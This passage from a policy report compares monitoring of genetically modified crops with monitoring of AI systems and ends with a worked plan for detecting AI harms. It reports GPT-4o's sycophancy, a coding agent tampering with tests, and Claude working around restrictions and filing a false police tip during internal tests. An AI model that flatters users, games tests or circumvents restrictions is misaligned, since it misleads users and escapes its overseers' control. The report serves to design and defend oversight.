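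The companies selling Bt maize never reported the Iowa case to the EPA and rejected Gassmann's findings, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's report *EPA Needs Better Data, Plans and Tools to Manage Insect Resistance* (2016).

On 22 November 2011 Jeannette Martinez, an EPA ecologist, wrote in an internal memo that Monsanto's efforts were "inadequate and likely to miss early resistance events". She suspected resistance in parts of Iowa, Illinois, Minnesota and Nebraska, and recommended starting the remedial plan for such cases (eFeedLink, 2011). She also objected that when a field failed, Monsanto collected insects from sites up to two miles away, although most adult rootworms stay close to where they emerged (Mother Jones, *Monsanto (Still) Denies Superinsect Problem, Despite Evidence*, 2011).

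Monsanto replied that the EPA had not proved resistance, according to MPR News' *EPA faults Monsanto in rootworm cases*. The company also said that its procedures were thorough and that the problem affected a tiny fraction of fields, No-Till Farmer reported.

### What counted as confirmed

The two sides could argue for years because the official definition of "confirmed resistance" depended on laboratory tests that worked badly for rootworms. The insects have one generation a year and are hard to keep alive in a laboratory. Tests on artificial food gave erratic results, and some susceptible larvae survive the toxin, so survival alone is weak evidence of resistance. Minutes of an entomologists' meeting, in the research database NIMSS, record that it was unclear whether the EPA could act on field damage without a confirming test.

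In August 2012, tests run with Gassmann's laboratory confirmed resistance in two Illinois counties, according to the University of Illinois site farmdoc. The following January, the EPA announced that Cry3Bb1 might no longer fully control rootworms in parts of the Corn Belt, but that the evidence did not meet the definition of confirmed resistance (AgroPages, *US EPA reviews on corn rootworm resistance to Cry3Bb1*, 2013). MPR News' *EPA confirms rootworm resistance in corn* (2013) nevertheless reported that the agency had verified resistance. Monsanto agreed to teach farmers about crop rotation and to keep measuring rootworms' susceptibility. It also said it would work with the EPA to revise the definition of confirmed resistance, which would help determine when Monsanto had to act.

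In December 2013 the EPA consulted its outside scientific advisers on pesticides, the FIFRA Scientific Advisory Panel. *A Set of Scientific Issues Being Considered by the Environmental Protection Agency* (2014), the panel's report, concluded that the existing monitoring was likely to be misleading. Companies sampled 12 to 15 rootworm populations a year at random, mostly in three states, and did not return to the same places, so they could not see how any one population changed over time. The panel wanted companies to look where resistance was most likely, such as near failed fields and where farmers grew the same Bt maize every year.

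The panel also proposed triggers based on how many rings of roots larvae have eaten, on a scale from 0 to 3. An average of 1.0 would start an investigation of maize that makes one rootworm toxin, and 0.5 would do so for "pyramided" maize, which makes two. Even these triggers come fairly late for the farmer, because each ring lost cuts the yield by 15% to 17%.

### The new American rules

The EPA adopted most of this approach in February 2016. Under its *Framework to Delay Corn Rootworm Resistance*, companies must investigate every report of unexpected damage instead of sampling random fields, and they must all use the same damage triggers. If the damage exceeds the trigger, the company must test the insects and immediately help the farmer control them, without waiting for the results.

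Once a test confirms resistance, prescribed remedies apply within half a mile of the field. The company must stop selling maize there that relies on the failed toxin alone, and pyramided maize containing that toxin needs a 20% refuge instead of 5%. The company must also warn local advisers and other growers who use the same toxin. The extra monitoring and control continue until tests show the resistant population is under control, or until the farmer switches the field to a crop that rootworms cannot live on.

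In June, the EPA's Office of Inspector General reported that Monsanto had opposed a remedial plan in the Iowa case because it did not accept that resistance had occurred. By the time it conceded, the growing season was over and the plan would no longer have worked. The report recommended writing such plans in advance, standardising the tests and letting farmers and researchers report directly to the EPA. The EPA accepted most of this, but argued that it had no means of investigating farmers' reports and that companies should continue to check them. Companies therefore still receive the first warning, although one that fails to investigate can lose its registration. One person told the inspectors that they had called a company about unusual damage and found it uninterested.

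By 2016 the best remedies had become less effective. Replacing a failed toxin or adding a second one helps only if the insects are still susceptible to the alternative. Rootworms resistant to Cry3Bb1 also resisted two similar toxins, and in 2013 researchers found resistance to the fourth and last toxin on the market. Beetles collected from two Iowa fields in 2017 resisted all four. Stopping sales does not quickly make a toxin effective again either. In one experiment, resistance to Cry3Bb1 lasted at least six generations without exposure, which would be six years in the field.

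Nobody knows how much of this an earlier response would have prevented. Unglesbee (2016) wrote in *EPA Under Fire on Bt* that the Inspector General thought weak oversight had probably sped up the spread, but the Inspector General's published report contains no such finding. Gassmann thinks resistance evolved independently in several places at about the same time, so containing it in Iowa would not have protected Nebraska. A quicker response could still have led farmers in the other states to rotate crops sooner.

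### Suspected resistance in Girona

Resistance to MON 810 in Girona is suspected but has not been confirmed. The first sign was unexpected damage by the Mediterranean corn borer in a 2021 field trial. EFSA's *Assessment of the 2021 post‐market environmental monitoring report*, published in December 2023, concluded that resistance alleges might be common enough there to cause damage. EFSA asked for more monitoring in the area and for measures to limit the spread of the suspected resistance.

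By then the company had added larvae from Girona to its yearly laboratory tests. The share that moulted despite the toxin rose from 4.3% in 2022 to 6.9% in 2023 and 8.2% in 2024, when it should have been below 1%.

The company did not treat the 2024 results as a sign of resistance. A year earlier it had dismissed low results because they were close to those of its laboratory strain. In 2024 the results for north-eastern Spain were also significantly below those of the laboratory strain, so that argument no longer applied. The company instead pointed out that the results showed no significant trend since 2016 and were within the range of past years. But it has tested Girona only since 2022, so any trend since 2016 depends largely on insects from elsewhere.

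Some of the evidence is reassuring. When the laboratory put 6,500 Girona larvae on MON 810 leaves in 2024, only one moulted. No farmers complained that year that the maize had failed to control pests. However, the leaves are more toxic than the stalks, and the laboratory never finished the follow-up test that might have settled the matter.

Messéan and colleagues call the company's 2024 response insufficient because it consisted of routine monitoring and general advice to growers. They want the company to tell farmers in Girona about the possible resistance, send people to inspect fields and try to breed a resistant colony for study. The company planned its first F2 screen there for 2025, four years and about eight corn borer generations after the damage. In the GMO Panel's model, there are only seven generations to respond once resistance alleles reach 3%, and nobody had measured how common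 those alleles were in Girona.

The industry updated its resistance plan in 2025 and clarified how to define and investigate suspected resistance. The plan still does not specify which remedies a company should use or when, although EFSA has asked for this since 2023.

### Why the responses were slow

In both countries, the company that stood to lose sales had a large say in whether the evidence was strong enough to require action. A precise trigger would have left less room for argument. Spanish farmers still have no clear threshold for reporting damage, and American companies had no common one until 2016. The Spanish laboratory test has a threshold of 99%, but a result below it has led mainly to more tests and arguments about what to compare the result with.

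Demanding proof before taking precautions made the delay worse, because the insects kept breeding in the meantime. Laboratory confirmation of rootworm resistance can take up to a year, according to Unglesbee. The test can also fail for reasons unrelated to resistance, such as the infection that killed the Girona colony. If a company is allowed to carry on as normal until resistance is confirmed, it benefits from a failed test.

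Even good evidence leads to slow action if nobody has agreed on the remedies in advance. The company, the regulator and the farmers must then negotiate while the problem spreads, each knowing what it would lose under a given measure. They are more likely to agree on fair rules before anyone knows which company or region will have to follow them.

### The cost of false alarms

Acting early also means acting on some false alarms. Bad weather or an ordinary pest outbreak can also damage a field. The EPA warned that unchecked reports from farmers would be piecemeal and anecdotal, according to its Office of Inspector General. If farmers gave up Bt maize because of a mistaken report, many would spray more insecticide. American farmers used 0.21 pounds of insecticide per acre of maize before Bt varieties arrived and 0.02 pounds in 2010.

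False alarms are a good reason to make the first response cheap, but a poor reason to wait for certainty. If *p* is the probability that a warning is real, *C* the cost of a precaution and *L* the loss it would prevent, the precaution is worth taking when:

*p* > *C*/*L*

A precaution that costs a fiftieth of the possible loss is therefore worth taking once the probability of that loss exceeds 2%. The advisory panel used similar reasoning when it accepted that lower triggers would mean more sampling and testing, because missing resistance in high-risk areas would be worse. The EPA's rules also require stronger evidence for costlier measures. Damage above the trigger leads to pest control in one field, while a ban on sales requires a confirmed test and covers a small area.

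### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI reacted to a warning within days after an update made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of the company's decisions.

The first warning came before release, when some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy as a risk but had no test for it in its release process. The results of its other tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

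The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to VentureBeat (2025), users widely reported that ChatGPT had become excessively agreeable. By Sunday OpenAI had accepted that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

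OpenAI made the same mistake before release that the maize companies made in the field. It had a warning from experts but no agreed rule for acting on it, so it relied on the favourable results of a user trial. Those results could not show whether the experts were right, because people often like flattery. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users to train the update, which it thinks helped cause the problem, so the trial had much the same bias as the training. A better rule would have been to delay any release in which expert testers notice a change that no existing test measures, until somebody has measured it. OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over such concerns, even when user trials look good.

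After release, OpenAI could act quickly because it controlled every copy of the model and still had the old version. The fault was also obvious and embarrassing. If an update slowly made users more dependent on the chatbot, they might not complain, and their extra use could look like success. The episode is good evidence that a developer can reverse an update within days, but weak evidence that it would do so for a less visible harm.

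### Graded responses for AI

A developer should decide before release what it will do at each level of evidence. The table applies this to the coding agent described earlier, whose developer promises that the agent tampers with tests in fewer than one in 10,000 tasks.

| Response | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Seven confirmed cases in 30,000 tasks | Look for the cause, enlarge the sample and notify the regulator |
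| Restrict a feature | Twelve cases, or an investigation still open after seven days | Require a person's approval before the agent changes a test |
| Roll back | The restriction does not bring the rate below the limit, but the previous version met it | Restore the previous version |
| Withdraw | No available version meets the limit | Stop offering the agent for unattended work |

Each promise has up to a 3% chance of triggering a false alarm, so a developer that tracks 50 promises could see one or two false alarms per release. That rate is acceptable when an alarm leads only to an investigation. A developer that finds twelve or more cases has no good reason to wait for further proof before restricting the feature, because a true rate exactly at the limit would produce that many in only about one in 14,000 samples.

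The seven-day deadline prevents a repeat of what happened in Iowa, where the argument was still going on after the season ended. If the developer cannot explain the cases in time, the restriction starts automatically. It should stay in place until a new sample shows that the rate is below the limit. For harms so severe that one confirmed case is the trigger, the restriction should start as soon as that case is confirmed.

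Somebody outside the product team, ideally an independent monitor, should count the cases. The regulator should be told as soon as the count reaches the trigger, even if the developer thinks there is an innocent explanation. The developer can still give that explanation, but the regulator should decide whether it justifies lifting a restriction.

Engineers must prepare for these responses by building a way to switch off individual features, keeping the previous version ready to run and practising restoring it. Rolling back can also cause problems, because the old version may have security flaws that the new one fixed, and other companies may have built products that depend on the update. The developer should therefore warn those companies when it restricts or replaces a model, much as American seed companies must warn nearby growers who use the same toxin.

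### Earlier triggers for open weights

Once a developer has released an open-weight model, it can only investigate a fault, publish a warning and offer a corrected version. OpenAI started to restore the old GPT-4o four days after it began releasing a faulty update. If its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had about 100,000 downloads a day, had contained a similar fault, people would have downloaded it about 400,000 times in those four days.

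A weaker warning should be enough to delay the release, because the harm can continue for as long as people use the copies. Suppose a suspected fault would cause $1 million of harm a week, and checking it before release would cost $500,000. A developer that hosts its model and could fix the fault within a week should delay if the fault is more than 50% likely. If copies of an open model stayed in use for two years, the harm could reach $104 million, and the developer should delay if the fault is more than about 0.5% likely. Real harms are harder to price, and some users would move to a corrected version, but the threshold for the open model would still be much lower even if these estimates were considerably wrong.

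For an open model, a vague concern from expert testers should therefore be enough to postpone publication until somebody has investigated it. If the developer releases the model in stages, as Casper and colleagues recommend, it should publish the weights only if no trigger is active at the end of the limited stage. That stage would not show what people could do by removing the safeguards or retraining the model, so the developer should test for this itself before publishing.

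## How well monitoring worked: who found the problems first

Farmers, customers, campaigners and university scientists noticed most of the known problems with genetically modified crops before any official monitor did, often years after the problems began. Some were unauthorised releases, in which a modified crop turned up where regulators had not allowed it, such as animal-feed maize in human food. The crop may be harmless in such cases, but they show whether anyone can tell where modified plants have gone. Other problems were harms from approved crops, which post-market monitoring exists to find.

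The times in the table run from a crop's approval or first sale, or from its last field trials if nobody had tried to sell it.

| Problem | Type | Who noticed first | How long it took | Was official monitoring designed to see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarLink feed maize in food, 2000 | Release | A laboratory working for campaigners | 28 months | No |
| Prodigene vaccine maize among soybeans, 2002 | Release | Government inspectors | The season after a trial | Yes |
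| Bt10 maize sold under another name, 2004 | Release | Outside testers | Up to four seasons | No |
| LLRICE 601 in the rice harvest, 2006 | Release | A rice mill or its customer | More than four years | No |
| LLRICE 604 in another rice variety, 2006 | Release | Outside testers | Unknown | No |
| Event 32 in maize seed, 2008 | Release | The developer | About two seasons | No |
| Modified wheat in Oregon, 2013 | Release | A farmer | Eight years | No |
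| Loss of milkweed from American fields | Harm | University scientists | About 13 years | No |
| Rootworm resistance in Iowa, 2009 | Harm | Farmers | Six years | Yes, but companies sampled fields at random |
| Suspected resistance to MON 810 in Girona, 2021 | Harm | People running a field trial | 23 years | Yes, but the company was not yet testing insects from Girona |

### The 2008 audit

The first six releases in the table come from an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for the US Congress. GAO's *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2008) attributes four of the detections to outside testing, one to a government inspection and one to the developer. Federal agencies concluded that none of the six had harmed human or animal health. The auditors could not say how many other releases there had been.

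Developers themselves reported most violations of the field-trial rules. Between January 2003 and August 2007, the Department of Agriculture recorded 712 violations or possible violations, including 98 in which modified plants might have escaped. Of those 98, 33 involved animals getting into a trial or eating the crop, and weather caused 17.

Over three years, the department's inspectors found only 18 breaches among 489 trial permits and 17 in 754 inspections of trials under a simpler procedure. They checked records and looked at the fields, but did not routinely test nearby plants for the modified gene. These inspections could reveal a missing buffer strip, but not pollen that had already drifted into the next field.

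Government inspectors were the first to find only one of the releases, and it was visible to the naked eye. In 2002 they saw maize growing among soybeans on a site where the company Prodigene had tested maize that makes a protein for a pig vaccine. They ordered the company to remove the maize, but someone harvested the soybeans first and took them to a storage facility holding 500,000 bushels. The government caught the mistake before the facility shipped anything and had all the soybeans destroyed.

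Developers had some reason to report their own problems, though they could report only those they had noticed. The EPA cut Syngenta's fine by 75%, partly because the company had disclosed that it accidentally sold unregistered Bt10 maize. The EPA also fined another company $72,000 for failing to report immediately a test result that suggested a release, and it kept the fine even after later tests showed that the result was wrong. Requiring immediate reports is sensible, because a company allowed to wait until it is certain could delay for a long time.

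The three federal agencies had no coordinated programme to check whether genetically modified crops already on the market were harming the environment, other farmers or food safety. GAO recommended one, and the agencies agreed only in part. Eight years later, GAO's *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016) found that the Department of Agriculture still had little data on modified crops mixing with others. Officials said they had generally not asked farmers about it because nobody had specifically requested the information.

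### StarLink maize

StarLink was a Bt maize containing a toxin called Cry9C. The protein survived heat and was slow to digest, like some food allergens, so in May 1998 the EPA approved StarLink only for animal feed and industrial use. The company had to get farmers to sign agreements not to sell it for any other use.

Taylor and Tick explain in *The StarLink Case* why those agreements were a weak safeguard. Only farmers know for certain which maize they planted, and they control only the first sale. Grain stores then mix maize from many farms. Pollen from StarLink could also fertilise maize in neighbouring fields, whose owners had not signed an agreement.

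In July 2000 a coalition called Genetically Engineered Food Alert began a campaign against modified ingredients and had a commercial laboratory test supermarket products. On 18 September *The Washington Post* reported that the laboratory had found StarLink DNA in taco shells. Kraft, which sold them, confirmed the result and recalled the shells four days later.

The FDA, which was responsible for keeping StarLink out of food, had no test to check the report. The EPA normally requires a company to supply a detection method when it sets a legal limit for a pesticide in food. It had decided that Cry9C in animal feed needed no limit, so it never asked for a method. The FDA eventually developed a test with help from Aventis, which owned StarLink by then.

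A suitable test would probably have revealed the problem sooner. *StarLink Corn Controversy* (Segarra and Rawson, 2001) reports that StarLink covered 0.44% of American maize land in 2000, and that Aventis thought about 12% of the StarLink crop might have reached food. If that 12% had been spread evenly through the national harvest, about one kernel in 2,000 would have been StarLink. The DNA test that the campaigners used can detect one in 100,000.

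Much of the evidence was gone by the time anyone looked. Aventis could not locate the 1999 crop, which farmers had grown on 248,000 acres, though it traced all but 1.2 million bushels of the 2000 crop. Food companies recalled more than 300 products. One group of economists estimated that maize growers lost between $26 million and $288 million in revenue.

Reports of illness did not help find the maize. According to CDC, the US public health agency, consumers began reporting reactions to the FDA only after news coverage of the recalls. CDC staff sent questionnaires to those whose symptoms suggested an allergy and collected their medical records, but could not confirm that the maize had made anyone ill. It may never have done so, but people had no reason to suspect their taco shells until the publicity began in September 2000. The timing of the reports is therefore better evidence of the publicity's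 effect than of the maize's.

In response, the EPA stopped approving crops only for animal feed and began requiring developers of Bt crops to supply a quick detection method before approval.

### Rice and wheat that nobody had approved

The new requirement did not help with crops that never reached the approval stage. In 1998 Aventis began field trials of LLRICE 601, a rice that tolerates the company's weedkiller. The company ended the trials in 2001 without seeking permission to sell the rice, and Bayer then bought the business. In January 2006, traces of a modified plant turned up in American long-grain rice.

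Three accounts differ on who found the illegal genetically engineered rice, but none credits a regulator. *Genetically Engineered Rice* (Endres and Gardner, 2006) credits Riceland Foods, the largest American rice cooperative. *USDA to Rubber Stamp Contamination of Food with Illegal Genetically Engineered Rice*, by the campaign group Center for Food Safety, credits one of Riceland's export customers. SourceWatch's wiki page *LibertyLink Rice* describes the customer as French.

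Riceland first assumed, reasonably, that the traces came from modified maize or soybeans carried in the same barges and railway wagons. The amounts were too small for a laboratory to identify the source. Riceland took more samples in May, many of which tested positive, and alerted Bayer in June. Bayer identified the rice and told the Department of Agriculture on 31 July. The department told the public on 18 August, after reviewing the rice's safety and approving a test to detect it.

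Identifying the traces took most of those seven months. Endres and Gardner suggest that developers submit a detection test for every variety they grow in field trials, including those they never intend to sell. With such a test, a laboratory might have identified the rice in January.

The last 18 days are harder to judge. Endres and Gardner think the wait helped, because officials could reassure buyers and offer them a test, and rice prices recovered within about a month. But until the announcement, importers had no reason to hold back shipments. Japan then banned American long-grain rice, and new testing rules effectively ended the trade with the European Union. Greenpeace later estimated the worldwide cost at $741 million to $1.285 billion.

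State and trade bodies then began testing other rice varieties, and in December the Arkansas State Plant Board reported that a second one contained LLRICE 604, another unapproved rice from the same developer. Government investigators established that both modified varieties had been at a Louisiana State University research station, but after more than a year they still could not explain how either had reached farmers' seed.

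Seven years later an Oregon farmer sprayed a resting field with the weedkiller glyphosate, and some wheat plants survived. The farmer sent samples to Oregon State University, where scientists identified a glyphosate-tolerant wheat that Monsanto had stopped testing in 2005. The Department of Agriculture announced the discovery in May 2013. Its investigators searched for over a year without finding out how the wheat got there. The discovery was partly luck, since a farmer who ploughed the field instead would have noticed nothing unusual.

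Outsiders found these crops because they had a test and a reason to use it. Campaigners wanted to show that modified ingredients were out of control, and export customers risked having shipments turned back. In Oregon, the weedkiller served as the test. Regulators had the legal power to inspect, but in most of these cases they had no way to identify the crop.

### Harms from approved crops

A DNA test can show that a crop is in the wrong place, but not that an approved crop is harming something else. The loss of milkweed from American fields affected millions of acres, yet it took much longer to find than most of the releases.

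Monarch butterfly caterpillars eat only milkweed, which used to grow among maize and soybeans across the Midwest. Older methods of weed control left much of it alive. Soybeans that tolerate glyphosate went on sale in 1996, and farmers who planted them could spray whole fields with the herbicide, which kills milkweed. In 1999 Bob Hartzler, a weed scientist at Iowa State University, and a colleague found milkweed in about half of the Iowa fields they surveyed. When Hartzler repeated the survey ten years later, only 8% of fields had any.

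No official programme was monitoring for this harm. A farmer questionnaire like the one for MON 810 would probably have missed it, because farmers would have reported fewer weeds as a benefit. Scientists could measure the loss only because they had a baseline from the 1999 survey, which was itself done three years after the soybean went on sale.

There is strong evidence that glyphosate removed milkweed from fields, but weaker evidence that this caused most of the monarch's decline. The ecologists John Pleasants and Karen Oberhauser estimated that the Midwest lost 58% of its milkweed between 1999 and 2010, and blamed this for much of the fall in the number of monarchs wintering in Mexico. Other researchers later used museum specimens to argue that both the butterfly and the plant had been declining since about 1950, long before modified crops were introduced.

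Monitors have looked harder for insect resistance than for any other harm. *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Transgenic Bt Crops* (2023), the latest full review by the entomologist Bruce Tabashnik and colleagues, covers 73 cases, each being one pest's response to one toxin in one country. By 2020, resistance had made the crop less effective in the field in 26 cases, up from three in 2005. In another 17, scientists had found an inherited loss of susceptibility but no evidence that the crop was failing. The remaining 30 showed no such loss.

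The count has since risen. In *Rootworm resistance to Bt associated with increased injury to corn pyramids*, Tabashnik and Carrière (2025) report at least 31 cases of resistance with practical consequences. In *Evaluating cross-resistance and synergy between Vip3Aa and Cry proteins from Bt*, Wang, Kerns and colleagues (2026), including Tabashnik, report at least 35, involving 11 species in eight countries.

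The 17 early warnings are the best evidence that monitoring can work when it has a specific target. In each case, somebody detected a change in the insects before the crop failed, leaving time to respond. In China, for example, Tabashnik (2025) reports that resistance in the pink bollworm, a cotton pest, rose while refuges were scarce and fell after they became more common. Monitoring was not solely responsible for this, because Chinese farmers had switched to cheaper hybrid seed that happened to include non-Bt plants.

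Even this count depends on where scientists look and what they publish. Inf'OGM's *25 years later insecticidal GMOs face insect resistance* points out that the 2023 review omits the damage to MON 810 in 2021. A country with no published tests adds nothing to the total, even if its insects are resistant.

### Two readings of the EU's clean record

Two decades of monitoring MON 810 maize have produced no confirmed case of unexpected harm. This is strong evidence of safety only if the monitoring was likely to detect any harm that existed.

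Let *h* be the probability, before any monitoring, that the crop causes a particular harm, and *d* the probability that the monitoring would detect that harm if it were there. After a clean record, the probability of the harm is:

*h*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *hd*)

Suppose the probability of harm before monitoring, *h*, is 10%. If the monitoring had a 90% chance of detecting the harm, twenty years of clean reports lower the probability to about 1%. If it had a 5% chance, they lower it only to about 9.5%.

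The value of *d* differs greatly between harms. It is high for sick livestock, which farmers would almost certainly notice, and close to zero for the loss of a rare moth at the edge of a field.

One way to estimate *d* is to look at how the system handled events it should have detected. Campaigners, not the company, alerted the Commission to the spread of teosinte, and the first sign of possible resistance in Girona came from a field trial. Neither event is a proven harm, but both were warnings that a working system should have detected on its own.

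Experiments designed to find a particular effect provide better evidence than general surveillance. Between 2000 and 2003, British researchers split more than 200 fields between crops modified to tolerate weedkiller and ordinary ones, then counted the weeds and insects in each half. They found fewer weeds and butterflies among the modified beet and oilseed rape, but more weeds among the modified maize. They detected in about three years the same kind of effect that took 13 years to discover in Iowa. A similar experiment on protected butterflies near MON 810 would help more to decide which of the two readings is right than another decade of questionnaires.

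There is also evidence from countries that grow more modified maize. In 2016 the US National Academies reviewed two decades of research and found no conclusive evidence that modified crops had caused environmental problems, but added that the complexity of ecosystems often made definite conclusions hard to reach. The review supports the first reading more strongly than the European monitoring does, because it draws on much larger plantings and many controlled studies.

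The European corn borer has shown no confirmed resistance in Spain, but *Sentinel monitoring for resistance to Bt toxins in European corn borer*, published in April 2026, describes increasing resistance in eastern Canada. Insects from one field in Nova Scotia resisted Cry1Ab, the toxin in MON 810, as well as two related toxins, so the species can evolve resistance to Cry1Ab. Spanish insects may still be susceptible, or the Spanish tests may have been too small to detect resistance. The F2 screen that EFSA has requested for this pest would help to determine which explanation is right.

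The evidence for the first reading therefore comes mainly from outside the monitoring system. Nobody has yet collected the data needed to decide between the two readings for rare effects or effects beyond the field.

### How AI incidents came to light

Who found the problem first varies more among recent AI incidents. Developers have been fairly good at catching hackers. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and traced it to a group using its model Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. The company was looking for this kind of misuse, had the logs and could follow the accounts involved.

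Users and victims have more often been first to notice harm to individuals. Users publicized the flattery of the updated GPT-4o within days. In other cases the harm happened in private. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents learned from his phone only afterwards that he had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months. Their lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. If the allegation is correct, the monitoring detected the danger, but no trigger required anyone to act on it.

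The sexualised images made with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, came to light because they were public. From late December 2025, users of Musk's social network X asked Grok to undress women and children in photographs, and it posted the results as replies that anyone could see. The victims complained, and journalists and researchers counted the images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. X limited the feature to paying subscribers in early January and blocked such edits of real people the following week.

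Outsiders could count those images only because Grok had published them. If it had sent them privately, the victims might never have known they existed. xAI ran the model, so it could have counted the requests from the first day and learned the scale of the problem without a campaign group's help.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October 2026, describes incidents that involved no outside users. While the company was testing Claude or using it internally, the model took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

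In one of these incidents, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The tip had been marked as spam, so the police had the evidence from the start but no reason to connect it with an AI company, and only Anthropic could do that. Monitoring designed to catch customers who misuse a model may easily miss what the model does in the developer's own tests, where there is no customer to investigate and nobody to complain.

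These cases suggest that developers detect harms they have prepared for and learn of many others from the people affected. But a success rate calculated from this handful of well-known incidents would be misleading, because companies choose which of their own discoveries to announce, while lawsuits and newspapers publicise the failures.

### The problems that nobody found

The table above, like any list of known cases, leaves out problems that nobody found. The list of crop cases also favours problems that are easy to prove. A laboratory can identify an unapproved rice from a few grains, so the list includes several such cases, but a slow decline in soil life or wild insects might never appear on it. Lists of AI problems have the same bias, because a shocking image is easier to document than a gradual loss of skill.

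The number of releases listed also depends on how hard people search. Testing prompted by the first discovery turned up LLRICE 604 in 2006. Without that testing, LLRICE 604 might have stayed in the seed supply for years, and the audit would have listed five releases instead of six.

Ecologists have a method for estimating how many animals they have not seen, and AI monitors could adapt it. Two teams search separately, and the overlap between their results indicates how much both have missed. If one team finds *a* cases, the other finds *b*, and *m* cases appear on both lists, the estimated total is:

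*N* = *ab*/*m*

Suppose a developer finds 40 cases of a certain fault in a month's logs, an independent monitor finds 30 in the same logs, and 12 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 100. Together they have found 58 different cases, so about 42 remain undiscovered.

The estimate is reliable only if the searches are independent and every case is about equally easy to find. If both teams use similar classifiers, they will tend to find the same obvious cases and miss the same subtle ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. The second team should use a different method, such as interviewing users who have agreed to have their conversations checked. Even then, the teams can count only faults that someone has already defined.

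## A worked monitoring plan for a frontier AI model

This plan is for an invented developer that hosts a general-purpose chatbot with 100 million weekly users and is about to release a new version. Most of the figures are assumptions. The table lists the main ones, and the text marks the others as assumed.

| Assumed figure | Value |
|---|---|
| Conversations | 50 million a day, or 350 million a week |
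| Annual sales | $10 billion |
| Cost of running the model | $2 billion a year |
| Cost of reviewing one conversation | $10 for a person, 5 cents for a strong AI model |

### Two predicted harms

A real plan would cover every harm that the developer takes seriously in its risk assessment. This example covers two, which are enough to show the method. The first is the use of the model for cyberattacks, which is rare and deliberate. The second is the model confirming a user's delusions, which happens more often and without anyone intending it.

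In a threat report on misuse of its models up to August 2026, Anthropic (2026) considers new ways of breaking into software less dangerous than the speed and reach that AI gives attackers at every stage. The developer therefore counts a case whenever the model gives working help with any stage of an attack on a system that the user has no apparent permission to test. It claims that this happens in fewer than one conversation in a million (assumed). Monitoring could prove this claim wrong, just as it could disprove the assumption that fewer than 1 in 1,000 corn borer alleles are resistant.

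For delusions, the plan can start from real figures. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. In 0.076% of them, Claude risked severely distorting the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion or supplying fabricated information. The plan assumes a rate of 0.08% for the developer's previous version, and the developer promises the new one will be no worse.

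OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that about 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. This figure describes the users, so it could rise without any change in the model. The developer should therefore use the model's answers as its indicator and record the users' condition separately.

Experts will disagree about some cases. Clinicians who judged ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. The developer therefore has three clinicians read each of 200 flagged conversations a week and uses the majority verdict. These verdicts also show whether the AI reviewer's standards are drifting.

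### How many conversations to check

By the 3/*n* rule, ruling out a rate above one in a million with 95% confidence takes about 3 million randomly sampled conversations with no case found. If we assume the reviewers catch only 90% of cases, it takes about 3.3 million.

People could not read that many conversations, because it would cost $33 million each time. A strong AI model could read them for about $167,000 and pass the ones it flags to human reviewers. Assuming it wrongly flags one ordinary conversation in 10,000, the reviewers would have to read about 330, for another $3,300. The developer repeats this check every month. At a true rate of one in a million, the reviewers would find an average of three cases per check, so the trigger of seven used earlier for the coding agent works here too.

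Delusions are common enough to monitor with a smaller sample. Each week the developer draws 1 million conversations at random and expects about 800 cases. The trigger is 900 cases, which chance alone would produce less than once in 1,000 weeks. If the rate rose by a quarter, the sample would contain about 1,000 cases and almost certainly reach the trigger. The developer makes each week's sample large enough to use alone because the maize questionnaire needed ten years of answers to reach its full sensitivity.

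The total can still hide a problem in one group, just as pooling three Spanish zones hid how little the corn borer tests could detect in any one of them. Assuming 5% of conversations involve users under 18, the weekly sample contains only 50,000 such conversations, with about 40 cases. A 25% increase would add only ten cases, which could easily be chance. The developer therefore draws another 450,000 conversations from this group.

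### False alarms and a second review

A random sample measures a rate but misses nearly all the individual cases. To stop an attacker, the developer has to screen every conversation, and then false alarms become the main problem.

Suppose help with cyberattacks rises to ten times the promised limit, so that 10 million conversations contain 100 harmful ones. A classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless conversations. It therefore flags 90 harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct.

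A stronger model can check the flagged conversations before a person does. We assume that it identifies 90% of the harmful ones and clears 99% of the harmless ones.

| Per 10 million conversations | One stage | Two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations that reach a person | 90 | 81 |
| Harmless conversations that reach a person | About 10,000 | About 100 |
| Share of flags that are real | 0.9% | 45% |
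| Cost of reviewing flags | About $101,000 | About $2,300 |

The second stage loses nine real cases and cuts the annual cost of reviewing flags by almost 98%, from about $184 million to $4 million. The stronger model may clear fewer than the assumed 99% of harmless conversations, because the ones that fool a classifier, such as those of professional security testers, are difficult to judge. If it cleared only 90%, about 1,000 harmless conversations would reach a person and 7% of the flags that person reviewed would be real, which is still much better than with one stage.

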